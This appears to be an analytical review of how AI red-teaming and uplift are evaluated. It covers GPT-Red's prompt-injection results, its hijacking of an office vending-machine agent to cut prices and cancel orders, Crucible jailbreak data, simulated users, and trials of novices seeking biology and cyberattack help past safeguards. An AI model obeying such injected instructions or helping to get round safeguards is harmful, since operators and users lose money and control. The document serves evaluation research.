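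OpenAI's technical paper describes the same comparison as one of *average* attack success rates, which is a different quantity. A likely explanation is that OpenAI took attacks from the contest, ran them on GPT‑5.1 and averaged the results. Only 4% of the attacks in the contest's benchmark were originally successes against GPT‑5.1. If this explanation is right, GPT‑Red practised on the target, while most of the human attacks were probably developed against other models.

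In the same paper, GPT‑5.5 roughly matched the humans with no special training as an attacker and no chance to practise on the target. Letting it practise raised its success rate a lot, and GPT‑Red's training raised it further. So the gap between 84% and 13% seems to come mostly from repeated trials and training, and it isn't good evidence that a model's first attempt is better than a person's.

The human attackers also varied widely. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity, while many others tried a few times and left. Dziemian and colleagues found five families of attack that worked across several scenarios with minimal changes, and four of them each came from a single person. An average over everyone's attacks describes neither the casual contestants nor these experts, and a dangerous attacker probably resembles the experts. A better test would give the contest's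 top ten the same number of queries to GPT‑5.1 as GPT‑Red had.

I would still expect GPT‑Red to win that test on most scenarios, because it doesn't get tired and works fast. 

OpenAI also replayed the contest's human attacks on its newer model, GPT‑5.6. None of them really worked, while new attacks by GPT‑Red succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. This doesn't show that people can't break GPT‑5.6, because the human attackers had no chance to adapt their attacks to the new model.

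### The vending machine

The contest took place in prepared scenarios, with the extra filters that companies put around their models switched off. But OpenAI also tested GPT‑Red on a live system, the AI agent that ran the vending machine in its office. OpenAI gave GPT‑Red a description of the agent and three objectives. GPT‑Red had to get the agent to cut an item's price to 50 cents, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and to cancel another customer's order. It practised on a simulated copy, then attacked the real agent and achieved all three.

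This is decent evidence that skills from training can carry over to a real product that the attacker only partly understands. However, the simulation closely mirrored the real system. Most outsiders would have to build their own copy or practise on the real system, where someone might notice their failures. OpenAI also reports no human attempts at the same three objectives, so the trial can't show whether an ordinary employee would have achieved them too.

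### What a success rate counts

The confusion over the 13% is a common problem with attack success rates. The same set of attacks can give very different percentages:

$$\text{rate per attempt} = \frac{\text{successful attempts}}{\text{all attempts}}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{scenarios broken at least once}}{\text{all scenarios}}.$$

In the contest, Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to break, and only 0.5% of attempts succeeded. But people broke it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds (35%). Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, and people broke it at least once in every scenario. An earlier contest showed an even sharper contrast. The talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports that people caused about one violation in every 25 chats but broke every agent.

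Persistence connects the two numbers. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker needs 139 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones aren't, because attackers learn and some scenarios may be impossible. The calculation still shows why a comparison between people and machines needs to give both the same number of attempts, or at least report how many each made. A machine that makes 1,000 attempts can look better than a person who makes ten, even if each of the person's attempts is more likely to succeed.

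Neither measure shows how reliably an attack works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time. This matters to an attacker who gets one chance before an alarm goes off, but not to one with unlimited tries.

### People who wrote scripts

The largest dataset on the subject comes from Crucible, a website where people practise breaking AI systems. Mulla, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Automated approaches solved 69.5% of the challenges that users tried with them, and manual ones solved 47.6%. These rates count all of a user's attempts at a challenge as one case, and the overall success rate per attempt was 1.97%.

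"Automated" here means that a person sent messages through a program, which may or may not have used a language model to write them. People also invented many of the strategies that the programs carried out. Of the 347 cases that counted as automated, 187 were hybrids in which the user also worked by hand on the same challenge. The hybrids succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the purely automated cases. Some of the hybrid successes may have come from the manual work.

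Users chose their own method, so the comparison could be unfair, but differences in which challenges they automated don't explain the gap. Judging by the rates that Mulla and colleagues give for each challenge, manual users would have had a success rate of about 48% if they had faced the same mix of challenges as the automated ones. Leaving out the two challenges that nobody solved by hand narrows the gap from 22 percentage points to about 17.

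The bigger problem is that someone who writes a program to attack a chatbot probably knows more about security than the average visitor, and certainly plans to stay longer. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. The method of sorting the sessions makes this worse. Mulla and colleagues had no direct record of who used a program, so they first labelled very long sessions as automated and sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual, then used a trained classifier and language models to sort unclear cases. A visitor who gave up after three messages therefore counts as a failure of the manual approach.

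When manual users succeeded, they were typically about five times faster. Mulla and colleagues warn that this is partly a selection effect too, because people don't bother to write a program for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes. They all work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and builds automated attack tools, so the main finding suits their employer. I don't doubt that automation helps on puzzles that reward trying hundreds of variations. But the 22-point gap mostly reflects who chooses to automate, and measuring how much the automation itself contributed would require an experiment that assigned the method at random.

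### The same success rate by different means

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, ran a much better controlled comparison. They registered their hypotheses in advance and gave people and a language model the same instructions. The target was a classifier that labels short personal stories as truthful or deceptive with 78% accuracy. Each attacker had to rewrite one story to flip the classifier's label without changing the story's meaning or length by much. Attackers had up to ten tries and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each.

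The researchers collected 330 attack sequences from people and 330 from a model, Llama 3.3. They dropped people who failed attention checks and the human rewrites that had drifted furthest from the original meaning, which left 223 human sequences. They also dropped model sequences with rewrites that were too short, leaving 278.

| Task | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie pass as truth | 52.7% | 90.6% |
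| Make a truth pass as a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

The classifier had labelled every story correctly before the attacks, so its error rate afterwards is each side's overall success rate, which was 52% for people and 54% for Llama. Llama was much better than people at one half of the job and nearly useless at the other, so the overall rates alone overstate how well it can stand in for a human attacker.

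The texts suggest why. When people changed a story to make it seem true, they used fewer words about thinking and gave more weight to what someone saw or heard. They did the reverse to make it seem false. Psychologists who study lying would predict this pattern. Llama made bigger changes than people did, but on these measures its changes moved the text towards "truthful" whichever goal it had.

Pfründer and colleagues then tested whether Llama's success came from attacking or just from paraphrasing. They had it paraphrase the same stories using a prompt that didn't mention lies or classifiers. This made 35.4% of the lies pass as truth, compared with 53.8% on the first try when the prompt stated the goal. So about two-thirds of Llama's first-try success came from rewriting the text in its usual style, and the rest from the instruction to deceive. Both prompts failed almost completely to make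 truths pass as lies.

Suppose a court used such a classifier on witness statements and tested it with Llama as the attacker to predict what people could do. The test would correctly show that liars can get through, but it would overstate how often unaided people manage it. It would also suggest that nobody can make an honest witness look like a liar, although ordinary people recruited online did so about half the time, spending a median of 26 minutes on the whole task.

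Pfründer and colleagues suspect that training for honesty left Llama without a working idea of what deception sounds like. That would fit with how poorly safety-trained models portray villains. But this explanation is a guess, because they didn't test a version of Llama from before that training.

The exact numbers probably won't hold for newer models. Llama 3.3 is an open model from 2024, far behind the best models of late 2026, and it worked from a plain prompt with no examples. It did best of the three open models the researchers tried, which is little evidence about the strongest closed ones. A newer model might well learn to make truths look false after seeing a few of the classifier's outputs. The experiment also targeted only one classifier, so people may have found that classifier's quirks rather than general signs of lying. The method of scoring each kind of goal separately should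 still be useful, because equal averages can hide opposite abilities.

### Matching the students

Sharma and colleagues compared GPT‑4o and a cognitive model with students in a hacking game where attackers could choose which machines to break into. Each student faced a network of either 40 or 500 machines and tried to steal a file from as many non-decoy machines as possible.

GPT‑4o's totals almost exactly matched the students' in the small networks, with 45 break-ins each in one layout and 25 each in the other. In the large networks, GPT‑4o broke into more real machines than the students, 20 against 16 in one layout and 12 against 7 in the other, while falling for about as many decoys. If that pattern is real, testing with GPT‑4o would overestimate what students can do in large networks, which are more realistic.

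I wouldn't put much weight on this result. Sharma and colleagues varied how random GPT‑4o's choices were, and the matches they highlight come from different settings in different networks. They also tuned the cognitive model to the students' behaviour, so neither model was tested on people it hadn't been fitted to.

The cognitive model has a lower average squared error than GPT‑4o (0.73 compared with 2.37), but the two errors may not be on the same scale, and if they aren't, the ranking could reverse. GPT‑4o's figures probably add up a whole group or count repeats, because there can't be 45 different break-ins on a network of 40 machines. Its errors are also all squares of whole numbers, as one would expect from totals. Some of the cognitive model's errors are as small as 0.0016, a difference of 0.04 machines, which looks like an average per student.

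A more basic limit is that two attackers can break into the same number of machines for different reasons. The study would be more informative about how attackers think if it compared the order in which students and models chose their machines, and what each did after hitting a decoy.

### Who writes the plan

*Autonomous Adversary* (2026) tested whether language model agents could move from one machine to another inside a test network, in two scenarios made up of ordered tasks. The agents worked entirely on their own, from a plan they had written first, or from a plan written by a human expert. In preliminary results, they completed more tasks with the expert's plan. They still failed often in all three conditions, mainly because they mishandled commands and credentials, lost track of what they had already done, or ran into an unstable test environment.

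AI attackers can do better than those failures suggest. *Links for 2026-05-15* (Axis of Ordinary, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The model completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. The institute estimates the same attack takes a human expert about 20 hours.

The advantage of expert plans suggests that a model working alone may be a poor stand-in for a skilled criminal who uses a model, because the criminal would bring a plan. A test without such a plan could understate the risk from experts even if it is about right for novices. The result may not hold for stronger models, which might plan as well as the expert did. Evaluators could check this by running their best models with and without an expert's plan, which would take little extra work once the plan was written.

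### What a fixed scenario leaves out

An expert's plan still starts from a goal that somebody else has chosen. The same is true of every comparison in this section:

| Comparison | Target | Goal | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-injection contest | Chosen from a menu by people, assigned to GPT‑Red | Fixed | Entry point fixed, wording free |
| Vending machine | Fixed | Fixed | Wording free |
| Crucible | Chosen from 30 challenges | Fixed | Free within each challenge |
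| Lie-detection experiment | Fixed | Fixed | Wording free, within limits |
| Student hacking game | Any machine in the network | Fixed | A small set of commands |
| Expert-plan study | Fixed | Fixed | Planned by an expert or the model |

These restrictions can make attackers look stronger than they are. Dziemian and colleagues point out that a real attacker usually can't see the victim's conversation with an AI agent and would have to find out separately which tools the agent has. They call their results an "upper bound" on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, which is too strong because GPT‑Red later did far better against one of the same models under similar rules. The results are better read as what those contestants achieved with unusually good information.

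The same restrictions can also make attackers look weaker. Suppose an automated attacker can break into 34 of 40 companies and a human attacker only five. If an evaluator assigns companies at random, the automated attacker succeeds 85% of the time and the human about 13%. This measures how well they break in but not how well they choose targets. A human who can tell which five companies are vulnerable will attack one of those and succeed every time.

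A test could include some of that choosing. In a separate experiment with ten data-theft tasks, OpenAI let GPT‑Red decide which task to attack next and apply lessons from one task to another. GPT‑5.5 had the same freedom and kept up with it on the easy tasks, but stalled on the harder ones. No people took part, and adding them would show whether humans and models pick the same tasks first and give up on the same ones, which a success rate doesn't measure.

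It is harder to test whether an attacker can come up with a new kind of attack, because the organisers would have to recognise a success they hadn't planned for. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT‑Red did not explore. A contest with a fixed list of scenarios can't measure that advantage, regardless of how many people enter.

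## Do simulated users behave like real people?

Contests and trials with human participants are slow and expensive. Hong and colleagues spent eight weeks on their laboratory trial, and some participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) worked through its questions over two months. A developer can't repeat that for every new model, so evaluators often have a language model play the user. It replies in seconds and can hold thousands of conversations. It also gives every tested model the same kind of user, which makes models easier to compare.

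### Building a simulated user

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, writes the simulated user's next message as

$$\hat{u}_t \sim S(\cdot \mid \pi, h_t),$$

where $S$ is the simulator, $\pi$ is a profile of the user and $h_t$ is the conversation so far. Safety tests usually add a hidden goal. The tested model answers the message, the answer joins the history, and the simulator writes again.

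*CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of chatbots that act as companions, is a typical example. Its simulator receives a persona, a scenario, a type of harm to test for and instructions on how to apply pressure. The companion doesn't see those instructions. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, the simulator also writes a short plan before each message, and software edits the typing in the messages to make them look less uniform.

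*Robust Critics* (2026) points out that there is no standard way to simulate attackers. Its simulated attackers start from public collections of harmful prompts. Evaluators also differ in how they end a conversation. *CompanionSafe* fixes the length in advance at one, three, five or seven turns, so its simulated users can't lose patience and leave. According to Chen, the simulated customer in τ-bench, a popular test of customer-service agents, stops only once its goal is met.

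Evaluators rarely check the simulated users as carefully as they check the scoring. *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that three experts scored 60 turns of conversation and agreed well with the automated judge. That is good evidence for the automated scoring, but it doesn't show that the simulated users behaved like real people.

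### Thirty tests from studies of real people

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* uses a benchmark called SP-ABCBench to compare simulated people with published studies of real ones. Four of its 30 tests compare attitudes, such as how much people worry about data collection. Eleven compare behaviour, such as whether people reveal more on a casual website than on a formal one. The other 15 check whether attitudes and traits correlate as they do in real people. Each of the twelve models tested had an average score between 50 and 64 out of 100.

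Those averages are hard to interpret because of how the benchmark scores behaviour. Let $r$ be how often simulated people do something in the condition where real people did it more, divided by how often they do it in the other condition. The score, before scaling to 100, is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,r & \text{if } 0 < r \le 1,\\[4pt] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{\ln r}{\ln 100} & \text{if } 1 < r \le 100. \end{cases}$$

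This formula leaves out the size of the human effect. If the change has no effect on simulated people, $r = 1$ and the score is 50. If 70% of them reveal something on the casual site and 50% on the formal one, the score is 54, even if the rates for real people are identical. A score above 95, which some behaviour tests reached, requires a ratio of more than 63. So exaggerated effects get higher scores, and the average behaviour score of 56 is a poor measure of realism.

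The attitude scores are more useful because they compare simulated answers with human ones. The average score of 66 means that simulated answers were typically about 0.7 standard deviations from the human average, which is a large error for a survey.

More detailed personas didn't reliably make simulated people behave more like real ones. One question asked whether people shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away. When the personas described general attitudes to privacy, 461 of 759 simulated people gave the most careful answer, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. When the personas were tailored to that questionnaire, 754 gave the most careful answer, so the extra detail removed nearly all the variation. In a different test, though, only the simulated people with tailored personas reacted to a link to a privacy policy, as real people had.

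Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and extra reasoning didn't help. The paper also warns against relying on such agents in adversarial testing, because they often followed security rules too strictly. Agents playing the targets of a scam would probably fall for it less often than real people.

### Customers who are too easy to serve

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers talking to an AI agent in 165 τ-bench tasks, such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with language models.

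Judging by the transcripts, this may be because simulators tended to supply names, dates and order numbers at once, while people waited for the agent to ask. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People also complained more when things went wrong. On a 100-point index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. When the researchers rewrote one simulator's prompt to correct the faults they had found, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

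The people in that study were also acting, since Zhou and colleagues paid them and told them what to want. None had to decide whether the purchase was worth the trouble. Chen avoids this problem by using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Most were parents seeking a partner for their child, and 793 of the customers paid.

Chen gave a simulator the first part of a real conversation, asked it for the customer's next message and compared that message with the real one. Another model rated both messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, but only 13.5% of the simulated ones did. When a real parent wrote that they were busy, the simulated parent asked about the price.

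The obvious remedy is to tell the simulator that it may lose interest. This table shows how far simulated messages were above or below real ones on the five-step scale:

| Simulator's instructions | Customers who never bought | Customers who bought |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona | +0.40 | +0.09 |
| Persona, plus permission to lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 |

Chen concludes that the instruction only moves the error from one group to the other, since the gap between the columns hardly changes. But even a perfect simulator could produce a gap like this. Suppose that at the same point in identical conversations, half the customers say they are busy and never buy, while the other half ask about the price and do buy. The customers know which half they belong to, but the simulator is given only the conversation, so if it is perfectly calibrated, it will produce the "busy" reply half the time.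 It will then appear too keen compared with the customers who never bought and too reluctant compared with those who did, which is the pattern in the second row.

A more hopeful reading is that simulators are too keen by default, and a simple instruction removes most of the average error, which went from +0.24 to −0.04. But even if the instruction makes about the right number of simulated customers lose interest, they may not be the ones whose real counterparts did. Chen tested single messages, so errors could still build up over a simulated conversation.

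Newer models can instead push back too often. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator built on GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

Luna's reaction to a challenge depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. It pushed back 21% of the time when the assistant's position was correct and 49% when it was wrong, while real users did so at similar rates in both cases (19% and 24%). Luna sometimes disputed the belief it was supposed to hold. Two Claude models reacted to challenges more as people do, but they argued far too much overall. Language models did all the labelling in this study, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, an evaluator can't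 apply a correction that assumes every simulator is too agreeable.

### People and their simulated twins

In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four language models without knowing which was which, then ranked them. GPT-4o repeated the experiment playing each participant, using their demographics, their description of their values and their stated preferences about AI.

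As a group, the twins ranked the four models in the same order as the people did, but individual twins were poor at matching their own human's choice. A twin chose its human's favourite model 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and 40.1% of the time when it read the human's actual conversations instead of holding its own. The people were not perfectly consistent either, but their ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time.

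Much of the twins' error came from the order in which they saw the models. They ranked the model shown first as the best in 44.9% of trials and the model shown last as the best in 7.2%, while people only slightly preferred the model shown last. Because Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, this bias largely cancelled out in the group ranking. An evaluator who always listed the models in the same order could get the group ranking wrong too.

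The conversations also differed. When the instructions called for a controversial subject, real people brought up abortion, immigration and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The twins tended to raise safer policy debates, such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. The twins also resembled one another much more than the people did, especially when talking about their emotional wellbeing.

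The models on the other side of the conversation also gave more opinionated and more flattering answers to the twins than to people. When a real user became more flattering, the model tended to flatter more in its next reply, but when a twin did so, the model flattered less. This could distort any safety test that depends on pressure building over many turns, because the simulated user may be changing the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure.

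GPT-4o was an old model by the time of this study, and the researchers used a simple persona prompt. A better simulator would probably match the individuals more closely.

### When one detail changes the person

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that better role-play might not fix. Suppose a company wants to compare two AI health coaches, one that uses technical language and one that uses plain language. It has a model play a 30-year-old man who talks to each coach. This looks like a perfect experiment because the same man tries both.

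The description "a 30-year-old man" leaves out almost everything about him, so the model fills in the rest from the conversation. A man discussing training loads with a coach who uses technical language sounds like an athlete, so the model may play one. With a coach who uses plain language, it may play someone who hardly exercises.

Now suppose that the coaches are equally good, that athletes rate any coach 8 out of 10 and that inactive people rate any coach 5. If the model plays an athlete 80% of the time with the technical coach and 20% of the time with the plain one, the average ratings are

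$$0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 5 = 7.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2 \times 8 + 0.8 \times 5 = 5.6.$$

The technical coach seems better by 1.8 points when the true difference is zero. In a trial with real people, random assignment would prevent this, because talking to a technical coach doesn't turn anyone into an athlete. In symbols, the simulation measures

$$E[Y \mid a] = \sum_x P(x \mid a)\,E[Y \mid a, x],$$

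where $Y$ is the rating, $a$ is the coach and $x$ is the kind of person. A fair comparison needs the same mix of people, $P(x)$, for both coaches.

The same thing could happen in a test of safeguards. Suppose a developer is testing whether a warning discourages people from pursuing a dangerous request. A simulator given the warning may infer that the user seemed suspicious and start playing someone more determined. The warning would then appear to make people more persistent, even if it would discourage most real users.

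Lin and colleagues looked for this drift by asking simulated users about things that the experiment couldn't change in a real person. In one experiment, an assistant either praised or criticised a book or film, and the simulated user then answered questions about topics such as race, citizenship and politics. For most models, the answers differed noticeably between the two versions. Some of that difference is due to chance, because each persona had at most 30 trials per version and the measure can't fall below zero, so random variation can't average out to zero.

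Adding details to the persona often reduced the drift. Facts closely related to the experiment usually helped, but general ones such as region and income sometimes made it worse. For GPT-OSS-20B, adding details made little difference in the book and film conversations.

### Why agreement proves little

An evaluator might run several simulators and trust the results on which they agree. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, tested this idea with six models, 60 survey questions and 12 countries. Each model estimated how many people in a country would choose each answer. The estimate from simulator $s$ is

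$$\theta_s = \theta_H + b + \iota_s,$$

where $\theta_H$ is the true human figure, $b$ is an error that all the simulators share and $\iota_s$ is the simulator's own error. Disagreement between simulators reveals only the $\iota_s$ part. If 30% of people hold an opinion and three simulators answer 49%, 50% and 51%, they agree almost perfectly and are all wrong by about 20 points.

Errors shared across simulators made up 58% of the error variance in Zerhoudi's data. Disagreement between simulators was still a useful warning, especially for differences between countries. If all the simulators overstate an opinion by 20 points in both France and Japan, their estimates of the difference can still be right. But discarding the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement only reduced the share of wrong ones, among those with a clear verdict, from 63.7% to 54.8%.

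Using five different models as attackers may therefore add variety without adding much evidence about real criminals. If all five keep going after ten refusals, they may just share a habit. Comparing two safeguards should be more reliable than estimating how often either one fails, because some of the shared error cancels. But it cancels only if the error is the same for both safeguards, and the drift that Lin and colleagues describe is a reason to doubt that.

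Data on real people helps much more. Zerhoudi measured the shared error in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five, which cut the average error from 19.4 percentage points to 12.9. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, had a small model predict which of two headlines readers had clicked more. It was right 53.7% of the time without extra training and 86.5% after they trained it on records of real clicks. Claude Opus 5.5, a much larger model, was right 72.1% of the time without that training. Evaluators have no comparable record of what thousands of attackers tried and when they stopped.

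### Malicious users and novices

These validation studies tested ordinary people who were shopping, answering surveys or chatting. No study seems to have compared simulated malicious users with real ones, or simulated novices with real novices attempting a dangerous task. Despite the word "adversarial" in its title, *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) simulates difficult users and explicitly rules out malicious requests.

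The lack of variety is the finding most likely to apply to simulated attackers, because it appeared in simulations of several kinds of ordinary user and again when one model imitated five hacker groups. It would matter most when simulating rare individuals. A simulated group of near-identical novices could easily have included no one like the one person who scored far above the rest in Reflection AI's trial.

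Simulated attackers probably also quit less readily than real ones, at least when they aren't given permission to quit. If a simulator keeps trying when a real attacker would have left, a forecast of attacks will be too high, but this doesn't matter when the aim is to find the most an attacker could achieve. Owiredu-Ashley found that a simulated attacker can also stay in the conversation but lose track of its goal. Evaluators should therefore record both how long it continues and whether it is still pursuing that goal.

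The effect on persistence is harder to predict. A polite simulator may accept a refusal that a real person would argue with. But in the customer-service study, GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. Changing approach that often is unrealistic for a customer, but it would help an attacker, so a simulated attacker could be weaker or stronger than a human one.

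Simulated novices also know too much. When Huang told Luna to use only the knowledge that the user had shown, the gap between how often it pushed back on wrong positions and on right ones shrank from 41 percentage points to 31, but it still challenged many of the assistant's mistakes. A simulated novice might likewise notice a bad instruction that a real novice would follow, and so get further with a chatbot's help. It would probably also get further without the chatbot, so the estimate of uplift could be too high or too low.

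Developers could test whether simulated novices behave like real ones by using chat logs from trials of real novices. Following Chen's method, they would give the simulator the start of a conversation and compare its next message with the one the person wrote. They could test simulated malicious users the same way, using logs from accounts they have banned for misuse.

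## What do trials with real people show about the help a model gives?

Tests with simulated novices can't yet show how much a model would help someone with little training, so several teams tested real people in 2025 and 2026, mostly in biology and computer security. Their results range from a large gain in accuracy to no detectable effect, and most are for models that are now out of date.

### How an uplift trial works

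The organisers first decide who will stand in for the attacker. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers experienced in such trials, who described recruitment as a central constraint. Trials also define "novice" differently. Hong and colleagues accepted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, wanted people who knew a little, and for three of their four types of weapon they required at least one college course in the relevant science but no completed degree.

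The organisers then assign participants to groups at random, so that only chance can make one group more talented or determined than the other. One group gets the model and the internet, and the control group usually gets only the internet. That restriction is hard to enforce now that search engines put AI answers above their results. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's network and devices, yet four of the 76 people in their control group reported using one occasionally. There is also no placebo for a chatbot, so people know which group they are in, and those with a model may try harder because they expect it to work.

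The uplift a trial measures depends on what the model is compared with. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report published with the model, Anthropic defines uplift relative to the tools available in 2023. A comparison with the previous model would usually show less uplift, and a series of such comparisons could hide a large total change. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

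Finally, the organisers define success, which may mean finishing a task, reaching a certain step or impressing an expert. If $p_1$ is the share of people who succeed with the model and $p_0$ the share who succeed without it, there are three common ways to express the uplift:

$$p_1 - p_0, \qquad \frac{p_1}{p_0}, \qquad \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

Researchers can report the effect of a model's help as a difference in success rates, a risk ratio or an odds ratio. If success rises from 5% to 17%, the difference is 12 percentage points, the risk ratio is 3.4 and the odds ratio is 3.9. Any of these measures can show that the model made people perform worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

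### Biology on a screen and in a laboratory

Two trials from February 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with time limits from 90 minutes to 13 hours. Some could only search the internet, while others could also use several leading models from mid-2025. The novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets.

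Novices with a model gave roughly three and a half times as many correct answers, a large effect, with adjusted accuracy rising from about 5% to just over 17%. The headline figure, that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is higher because it is an odds ratio.

Although 57 people took part, the results on six of the eight sets come from only ten of them. These ten had no science background and did all the written and multiple-choice sets, alternating between working with and without a model. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically did a single coding task each.

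Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices had at least 90 minutes. Experts might have done better with the same amount of time.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This figure deserves little weight because it comes from an automated analysis of people's written notes and includes everyone who didn't mention any difficulty. The same analysis found signs of a model refusing a request for 22% of people in the control condition, even though they had no model.

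In Hong and colleagues' trial, 153 novices had to do physical work in a fully equipped laboratory. They had 39 four-hour sessions and a list of goals, but no instructions on how to reach them. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks that together model the production of a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

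With two more completions, the AI group would have come out ahead. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few completions, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its main result is therefore consistent with the model being useless or helping a fair amount.

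Hong and colleagues combined all five of the trial's tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they added after the fact. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On this estimate, there is about an 85% chance that AI helped at all, and a dramatic average effect is unlikely, at least for novices using the models of that time.

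People with AI often got further than the controls even when they didn't finish. For 21 of the 22 steps that the organisers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead will show up again at each later step unless something cancels it. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the controls, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

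### Attacks on practice networks

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the main trial in computer security. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the study from researchers at RAND, a research institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, about half of them using AI, attempted three complete attack chains on practice systems. Some were novices and others had technical backgrounds.

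Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Most of the estimates for finishing whole chains were not statistically significant, so this difference is only weak evidence that AI helps novices more.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Among novices who finished a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times faster, although this difference was not significant either. It may understate the benefit, because if AI helped some weaker participants finish, their times would raise the AI group's average, while people of similar ability in the control group failed and were not counted.

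Refusals also slowed participants down. Half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those, or about one in five AI users, had to follow up three or more times. RAND's trial therefore measured capability and safeguards together. Hong and colleagues' trial comes closer to measuring capability alone, because the safety filters were off. An attacker with months to spare might eventually get past refusals that took up much of a volunteer's day.

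Newer AI has made RAND's result out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

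This retest involved no novices, but someone who can install the agent and describe the goal could probably repeat it. The retest doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from replacing a chatbot with an agent, since both changed at once. In one case, a model also built on progress that a different model had left on the target, so a fresh system might take somewhat more time and money.

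### Smaller trials and developers' own

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows how little a very small trial can establish. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would still give the AI group a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished.

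Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy, because a trial can't detect much uplift if most of the control group succeeds. Hong and colleagues later had the opposite problem, with a task that was too hard. The pilot's team also argues that uplift studies should replace formal hypothesis tests with detailed description. Detailed records are useful, but without some check on chance, it is easy to mistake a random pattern among ten people for a real effect.

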